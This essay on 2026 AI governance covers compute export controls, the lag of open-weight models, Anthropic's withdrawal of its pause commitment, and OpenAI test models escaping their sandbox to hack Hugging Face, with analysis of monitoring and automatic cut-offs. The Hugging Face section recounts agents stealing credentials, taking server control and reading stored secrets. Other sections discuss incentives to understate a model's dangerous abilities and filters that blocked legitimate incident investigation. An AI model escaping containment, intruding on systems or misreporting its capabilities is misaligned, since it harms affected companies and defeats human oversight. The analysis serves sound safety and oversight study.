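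Horinger has around 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or closer to 5 per cent using the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's trends page gives for Colossus 2. The gap will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, by which time Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

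Of the four properties, the Horinger study also shows more clearly that large sites can be detected than that they can be measured. Two analysts using commercial satellite images found the buildings and could see some of the cooling fans turning. But the study's 90 per cent interval for the site's computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers.

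Even with seven per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or between 21 and 80 days across the study's interval, on the same assumptions as in the cost table. Weak software would probably make it slower in practice. So export controls can keep China far behind in total capacity without preventing a Chinese developer from training a model that California would regulate. The controls are working if their purpose is to preserve an American lead, but a 14-fold gap may not be enough to keep a specific dangerous ability out of other countries.

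### Smuggling, scattered sites and a second supplier

Some chips get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 to 100,000 chips, roughly equivalent to another Horinger if they were H100s. Some officials want location tracking built into chips to make smuggling harder.

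Smuggling on this scale does not close the national gap. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But a group that wants to train one model doesn't have to match Nvidia's output. Export controls that leak can still slow down a country, but they are a poor safeguard when one leak is enough to cause the harm.

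Splitting a training run across scattered sites would make it harder to detect, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that joins computers in 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a data-centre contractor, and its article is weak evidence that anyone could train a leading model this way. If the figure held for large training runs, a developer could divide the work among buildings too ordinary for satellite analysts to notice.

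A second supplier would be a more lasting problem for export controls. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The system was already handling substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This shows that Huawei's chips can run a popular model well, but training one is more demanding. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes Chinese developers' preference for training on Western chips to the unstable and poorly documented software for domestic ones, which they can still use at extra cost when they have to. Some have started training on domestic chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

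The controls themselves have probably sped this up. According to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs, so it gets hardware from Huawei, which in return gets engineers who make its chips usable. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. This is the separate supply chain that Sastry and colleagues worried about. It is still much smaller, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. But once a developer moves to Huawei's chips, Washington can no longer influence it by restricting Nvidia's.

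### The lag of open-weight models

The American lead looks much smaller in models than in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and identifies the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

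Other measures give a longer lag. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, is as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what an open-weight model can do on unfamiliar tasks. Companies may also have had stronger models in-house that none of these comparisons include.

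Even ten months is less than the chip gap would suggest. If methods improve tenfold a year, a 14-fold disadvantage in compute amounts to a delay of about 14 months. The gap may be smaller partly because no company devotes its entire largest site to one training run, and probably also because of distillation. More chips also let a company run more experiments and serve more customers, which a comparison of the best models doesn't capture.

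Once people can download a capable model, the important cost is the cost of running it, which no training threshold covers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If that rate held for attacks like these, a $1,000 attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

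GLM-5.3 also illustrates how little the size of a model's training run may reveal about its abilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the developer, Z.ai, as saying that the model used the same base model as its predecessor and that every gain came from further training. Both laws can count that extra training towards their totals, but a modest addition may still bring a large gain in hacking ability.

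### What erodes first

Governments first lose control over models whose weights the developer has already released. Chip controls can limit how many copies of a model someone runs and how fast, which matters if an attacker wants thousands of AI agents at once, but they don't limit how many people have the weights. Safeguards inside the model don't help much, because users can remove them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The safeguards can also be weak to begin with. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

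New rules on open weights could affect only later releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it. The US government's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An American ban would not have stopped Moonshot AI or Z.ai.

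Control over a fixed dangerous capability is lost next, and this may happen sooner than the cost table implies. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to train a model with a given capability falls from California's threshold to the EU's in a year. But an attacker doesn't need to train a model if an open-weight developer publishes an equally capable one within three to ten months. A compute threshold delays the spread of a capability only while everyone able to train such a model keeps the weights private, and companies whose business is to release the weights already do some of the largest training runs.

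Control over the newest models should last longest because they need the largest sites and the most chips, and at that scale the concentrated supply chain still gives the United States and its allies real power. This control gives them a head start, which AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, sees as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before the same hacking abilities are available without the same safeguards. A few months is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, but the same head start helps much less against a biological weapon because it is very little time to build up stocks of vaccines or protective equipment.

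## Anthropic's pause commitment and its dependence on others

A company that leads its competitors by a few months can use that time to let its safeguards catch up with its models. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, whether or not it had a lead. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 because it expected that its competitors would not pause too.

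### From a promise to a set of plans

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

The promise included an exception from the start, and Anthropic later broadened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI that gives their own views, traces this history. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, set a much less demanding condition. Anthropic might lower its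 own safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

This escape clause was in a footnote. The announcement of the same version, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, omitted it when restating the company's core commitment not to train or deploy models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

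In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is reasonable, but changing a standard just as the company had to meet it looks suspicious.

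Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so first or if it has a clear lead. After readers asked about this, Anthropic added in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, though any company has that freedom.

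Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still contains two promises to delay, both in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
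- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make an equally strong argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

In a close race with one careless competitor, neither promise applies. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to plan for.

### Who had to act

In February 2026 Anthropic described what it had originally hoped the policy would achieve. Most of it required somebody else to act.

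| What Anthropic hoped for | Who had to act | Result by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and releasing models | Anthropic | Largely achieved for ASL-3 |
| Competitors adopt similar policies, which become industry standards or inform laws | Other companies and legislators | Similar frameworks, and laws requiring companies to publish them |
| Evidence from a crossed threshold persuades others to require safeguards too | Other companies and governments | Mostly failed |
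| Governments help with safeguards that no company can build alone | Governments worldwide | Had not happened |

The pause depended most on help from governments. Anthropic recognised that it probably could not build the highest levels of protection, such as defences against misuse by a state, on its own. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would cooperate. A pause would then have lasted until the shared safeguards were ready, but if governments had not helped, Anthropic might have had no way to end it.

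The commitment therefore depended on this assumption, but anyone who read only the promise would not have known about it. The escape clause disclosed that Anthropic's restraint might depend on other developers, but not that the company also needed governments to make the later safeguards possible.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its test results, especially in biology, were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders. The political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. And the requirements at higher levels were very hard for one company to meet, above all security against the best state hackers. These reasons reinforce each other. A government reluctant to regulate can easily wait for better evidence, and a company cannot meet the standard without government help.

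The company considered defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat their purpose. Easier definitions would have kept the promise in form while removing most of its value, and this would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

The three reasons rest on an argument about collective action. In the July policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Semafor reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, asking what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead".

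An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent

If one company pauses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. The company gives up a year of progress, and most of the danger remains. If it was the most careful of the five, with a chance of 0.5 per cent, its pause lowers the total by less than half a percentage point. Each of the five can reason this way, so none pauses, although all five might prefer a rule that stopped them all.

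The argument is much weaker for a company in the lead. If only one company has a dangerous model and the others are six months behind, its pause removes all the risk from such models for those six months. When he wrote about the change in April, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead, and he complained that the company was now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. The appendix only partly addresses this, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is in the lead, and companies keep their best models secret.

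Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It dropped the promise based on a forecast of how competitors would behave, well before the promise would have required it to pause. Acting early gave outsiders time to adjust, but it also means nobody knows whether a pause would have shamed or persuaded anyone else into joining.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

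A burdensome promise can also distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's own justifications. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to build very expensive safeguards or pause. Anthropic ran and judged the tests itself, so it had a reason to conclude that the threshold was still some way off, which could have misled the public about the risk.

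The escape clause would not have solved the problem. Williams and Freund note that a company that wanted to use it would have been tempted to understate how much its own model added to the danger.

Events in February 2026 show how much room there was for judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and that it had to rely on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

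Crossing the lower threshold would not have forced Anthropic to stop, though the timing looks bad. The company would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model that pursues the wrong goals, and it published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

The higher threshold is a better test of the incentive. Anthropic declared it met in November. According to Zinner, the company had told investors in an earlier filing that it "may imminently" do so. By then the declaration required much less of Anthropic. Under the new policy, the company must do security research, closely monitor its own AI development and have its risk reports reviewed externally. The strong argument for safety and the protection against state hackers are now only recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to put much stronger safeguards in place, pause or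 invoke the escape clause.

This fits the claim that the pause commitment discouraged candour, but it is a single case, and Anthropic may simply have reached the threshold in November. METR's doubts about the July models suggest that some reluctance to be candid may have continued after the commitment ended.

### GovAI's researchers and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the clause to avoid acting on it, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a commitment it will break. They had never thought a pause was likely.

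They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while publishing a report that admits to high risk and then releasing the model will attract less attention. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, because the company would have given up so much revenue.

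Williams and Freund's other main worry is that other companies will copy Anthropic. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. If the company that invented the approach calls its promises unrealistic, the others have an excuse to weaken theirs, and they may do so without adding the new reports. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

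Other critics regard the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These assurances may have led people to take jobs at Anthropic or stop criticising it.

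Hubinger replies that he was describing the limits in the policy, and never claimed that the company could not change them. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to pause has little value to outsiders if the company can cancel it whenever pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic benefited from the trust of people who thought it could not cancel. Williams and Freund, who mostly defend the change, agree that the company failed to correct that impression.

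The critics object that Anthropic made the promise in the first place, and they think it should now be trusted less. They do not generally think it should have kept the promise whatever the consequences. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable, and Mowshowitz thinks abandoning a promise early is more honest than quietly breaking it later. The criticism seems right, and the loss of trust extends to other companies. A developer that sincerely promises to pause in 2027 will find it harder to convince anyone.

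### What survived

Anthropic still commits to maintaining the ASL-3 filters and security already in use, regardless of what its competitors do. These safeguards never depended on anyone else. Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite weakened only promises about future protections.

Imitation by other companies also had lasting effects. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies now use similar filters against questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have since required developers to publish such frameworks or asked them to in codes of practice. A state's disclosure law still applies to a company that drops its promise to pause.

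Under the rewrite, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, including on internal models that pose significant extra risk, and sets itself public safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. This is real progress, but a company that sets its own goals and grades its own results can avoid the hardest goals.

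Anthropic's old policy had no threshold for hacking but listed it as an ability under active assessment. The company dropped that listing about six weeks before it announced Mythos. It still withheld the model from the public, so it could show restraint without a written promise.

This case is a partial collapse because the policy's benefits relied on different people. The promise to stop at the most dangerous levels depended on governments and competitors, and it lost its value when they did not do their part. The filters, the published frameworks and the internal pressure to build safeguards remained useful because they did not need a coordinated pause. The incentive to understate a model's abilities is closer to reversal, since the promise could have made Anthropic's testing less honest.

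### What governments did in 2026

Anthropic's pessimism about Washington was reasonable in February but out of date ten weeks later. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements, announced on 5 May, for the government to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the shift partly to models like Mythos that can find security flaws very quickly. Officials had not acted on ambiguous biology tests, but they seem to have acted quickly on this more visible danger.

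The president signed an executive order on frontier AI on 1 June. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that, in the week the order was signed, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft AI bill and OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules.

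On 12 June, however, within two weeks of an order that called for voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, treats the result as licensing in practice.

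Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House discussed its framework for testing AI models with the large AI companies but had no plans to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A company outside the group cannot prepare for tests it has not seen, and the public cannot judge whether a model passed.

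At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and reports plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

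Europe relied more on written law. Since 2 August the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers think the Act exempts such testing as research.

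### Absent, erratic and well-directed political will

Governments may act, so a company deciding whether to promise a pause has to consider at least three possibilities.

Political will is absent if governments leave developers alone, as Anthropic thought the US government was doing in February. In that case, a company that pauses can expect no government help, and its competitors lose nothing by continuing.

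Government power is erratic if the government acts forcefully but companies cannot tell when it will act, against whom or on what evidence. The American record from June to September fits this description. Export controls kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, but a company could not have planned a pause around them, because no public rule required the government to stop a competitor with an equally dangerous model. Erratic power may even strengthen the incentive to stay quiet, because a developer that reports a worrying test result might have its product taken off the market for weeks while a less candid competitor keeps selling.

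Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment needed political will directed toward published criteria tied to danger, the same duties for every developer with a comparable model, and a known way for a restriction to end. The EU comes closest to providing this, because its powers are public and apply to any company that sells in its market. But the Commission has barely used them, and keeping a model out of Europe does not stop its developer from using it internally or selling it elsewhere.

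In its latest proposals, Anthropic asks for political will of this kind. In September its chief executive called for the industry to slow down and set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, as the old pause did, but this time the company stated that dependence in the plan.

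*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary, notes that three of Anthropic's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed to the idea within hours. Agreeing is easy until somebody has to slow down, and Anthropic itself has incentives not to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone. He adds that its business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

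In November, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he proposed legislation that would include compulsory testing and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Such a law would bind Anthropic's American competitors as well as Anthropic, which no version of Anthropic's own policy could do. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support, so until a law like this passes, even companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle.

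## The Hugging Face intrusion and the speed of human response

A company or government that is willing to stop a dangerous AI system also needs enough time to do it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days inside its network. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible.

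### The July timeline

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It switched off the filters that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more active research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but the isolation failed.

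The models then searched Hugging Face for the answers to the exercises, with no person directing the individual steps. They took passwords and private source code and gained administrator control over several groups of servers. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to contain test answers.

The times below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

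| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Models reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Models first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Models first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were behind it |
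| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

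The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI staff investigating what looked like a separate problem found Hugging Face passwords among some stolen files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords because of the attack.

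### Where the time went

Response time has four parts:

response time = detection + diagnosis + decision + execution

Detection ends when a person notices a problem or a monitoring system flags it. Diagnosis ends when responders understand the problem. The decision stage ends when someone with authority chooses a response, and execution ends when that response takes effect.

At Hugging Face, 57.6 hours passed between the first loss of internal data, early on a Saturday, and the last recorded action on Monday afternoon. The company's software, which used language models to sort security alerts, correctly linked several weak signals into one attack. But *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the alert was not marked critical, so the on-call team did not hear about it at once. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI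 agents*, from the security company Kaspersky, adds that Hugging Face's systems had blocked many attempts over several days without anyone responding. Some of the 57.6 hours, perhaps most, therefore passed between detection and the start of diagnosis. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Once people were working on the problem, AI agents helped them analyse the attack records in hours, where the work would usually have taken days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched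 to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, and now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it, a hedge that takes little effort.

OpenAI's response took much longer:

- Detection took 11.5 days, from the models' first internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July.
- Diagnosis and decision took at most 5 hours and 34 minutes, the time from the alert until staff began to stop the tests. Connecting the activity to Hugging Face took until the next day.
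- Execution took about ten days to complete. OpenAI had shut down the known work on that family of research models by 23 July, but found and stopped one more copy on 29 July.

The count starts too late, though on these figures detection was the worst part. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed a model getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same set of hacking exercises. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that models had gained administrator control of a software service inside the test environment. They took the service offline that day and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, models were on the internet again.

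Twenty-two days passed between 27 June and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests, and a failure to detect anything explains only part of that delay. People had seen a warning, partly understood it and decided to carry on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A person working at an ordinary pace could have stopped the tests two weeks before the models entered Hugging Face, so the models' speed is a poor excuse for that part of the delay.

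Speed mattered more once they were inside. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a team that waited until morning could easily have missed all of it. Speed also mattered during the 5 hours and 34 minutes on 19 July, when models inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. One model also completed its assigned exercise three minutes before staff began to stop the tests.

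### One action every 22 seconds

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is a period of 107.8 hours:

17,600 / 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. The pace was uneven. According to noze, investigators counted 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, when there was one every 11 seconds on average.

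These figures include only the actions that investigators could recover. Because most of those actions failed, the figures are a poor measure of harm, though they do show how much the defenders had to examine. In the passages that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that the few successful steps were hidden among thousands of failures. Reconstructing them all by hand was impractical.

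If a person had to approve every action and spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing the whole campaign would take 147 hours, longer than the campaign lasted. The busiest day would require nearly three reviewers on duty at all times. A large company could staff that for one attack, but it runs far more than one set of agents, and 30 seconds is rarely enough to see that an innocent-looking request is a step towards a break-in.

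Approval is still useful if people save it for rare and serious actions. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or refers it to the user. The July tests did not use this checker, but when OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

Incident reports can do almost nothing to stop an attack this fast. New York's new law allows 72 hours for a report, enough time for about 11,800 actions at the average July rate. If that period had begun when the models first obtained Hugging Face's internal data, it would have ended 14 hours after their last recorded action. But reports can still help other people. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within three days of its end, which put it in contact with OpenAI before OpenAI knew that its own models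 were responsible. OpenAI then reported the flaws its models had exploited to the software's maker, which fixed them.

An emergency meeting is also too slow if nobody may stop anything until it has agreed. It is better used to decide when to restart. OpenAI has moved towards this arrangement. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the July rate, about 160 actions could take place in that hour.

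OpenAI believes that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but its engineers made the estimate after studying the attack, and a good alarm on 27 June had not been enough. The more important change is probably that staff now have to stop a test unless they can explain the alarm. In June they let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

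### Limits set in advance

Several of Hugging Face's protections worked during the attack without anyone having to react. The models twice tried to enter the company's main production database and failed, because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. Another control stopped them from running their own code in the company's build system. But Hugging Face did not limit how many times one key could register devices on its private network, and the models used one key to do so 181 times. A cap of ten would have blocked every registration after the tenth, even at a weekend.

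Limits like these don't become useless because an attacker is fast, but they can fail if it makes enough attempts. Kaspersky suggests that an AI agent can try five hundred routes where a human hacker might try five. If each route independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is

five routes: 1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 1 per cent

five hundred routes: 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

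So a barrier that is good enough against people may be much too weak against software that keeps trying. OpenAI's isolated test environment was a limit set in advance, and the models got past it.

An automatic cut-off can restore some of the protection by reacting to the failures. If the system blocks the source after 50 failed attempts, the chance of a successful attack in this example falls to about 10 per cent. Kaspersky recommends temporarily blocking or slowing down any user or system that produces far more errors than usual. An attacker could stay below the limit by working slowly, but this would also give people more time to notice the attack.

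### Automatic stops after the flash crash

Financial markets have much more experience with automatic stops. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

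The market was already falling when a large investor started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme set its rate of selling by trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began passing them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, although together they kept only about 200. The extra volume caused the programme to sell faster.

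At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The pause was too short for any committee to act, but it gave buyers a chance to return.

However, the pause covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' value moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. The circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the 1987 crash, which halt the whole stock market after a large fall, never triggered.

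Regulators then added pauses for individual shares and tightened the market-wide rules. Under the rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the main share index halts trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The market reopened each time, but it is hard to know how prices would have moved without the halts.

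Trading pauses have also caused trouble. The first pause in an individual share, in June 2010, was a false alarm that followed mistaken trades in the Washington Post Company. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Many of the funds hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade the shares in it.

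China had the worst experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced one that closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. It was meant to calm panic, but it gave investors who feared being locked in a reason to sell before the limit took effect, which may have deepened the falls.

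Whether an automatic stop is worth its false alarms depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of stopping for no reason and *L* the loss from failing to stop a real attack. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

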